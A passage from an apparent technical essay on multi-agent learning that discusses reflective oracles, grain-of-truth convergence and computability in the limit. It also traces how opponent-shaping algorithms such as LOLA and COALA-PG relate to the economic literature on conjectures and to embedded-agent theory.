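No approach singles out one solution. With oracles, for example, if a program outputs 1 exactly when the oracle answers that it will do so with probability above ½, then "yes" and "no" are both correct answers. Different oracles can therefore lead the same agents to different outcomes, and the grain-of-truth result assumes that all the agents consult the same one. That assumption is a strong form of coordination, much like assuming that two COLA players were trained together.

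"Computable in the limit" means that a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer, without anyone knowing how close the current guess is. An agent that is only computable in the limit can't be run as specified, whereas the linear duopoly can be solved with a pocket calculator.

### What has reached the algorithms

The learning rules were mostly connected to economics after they had been developed. LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping existed before Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff described them as conjectures. Willi and colleagues reached their consistency equations through higher-order LOLA, and their review of related work covers opponent modelling and differentiable games but not the economic literature on conjectures. The clearest case of an algorithm built on conjectures is the machine in the second human experiment, which played a game where each player's action was a single number.

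None of the learning algorithms described earlier, from LOLA to Advantage Alignment, uses reflective oracles. The influence has instead run from the algorithms to the theory. Meulemans led the work on both the embedded-agent theory and COALA-PG, the learning-aware policy gradient. The theory starts from the flaw that such learning-aware methods share. Meulemans and colleagues offer their agents as an idealized model of systems built on language models, which also predict actions and observations in one sequence. However, the convergence theorem requires a grain of truth, and training a network on text does not guarantee one.
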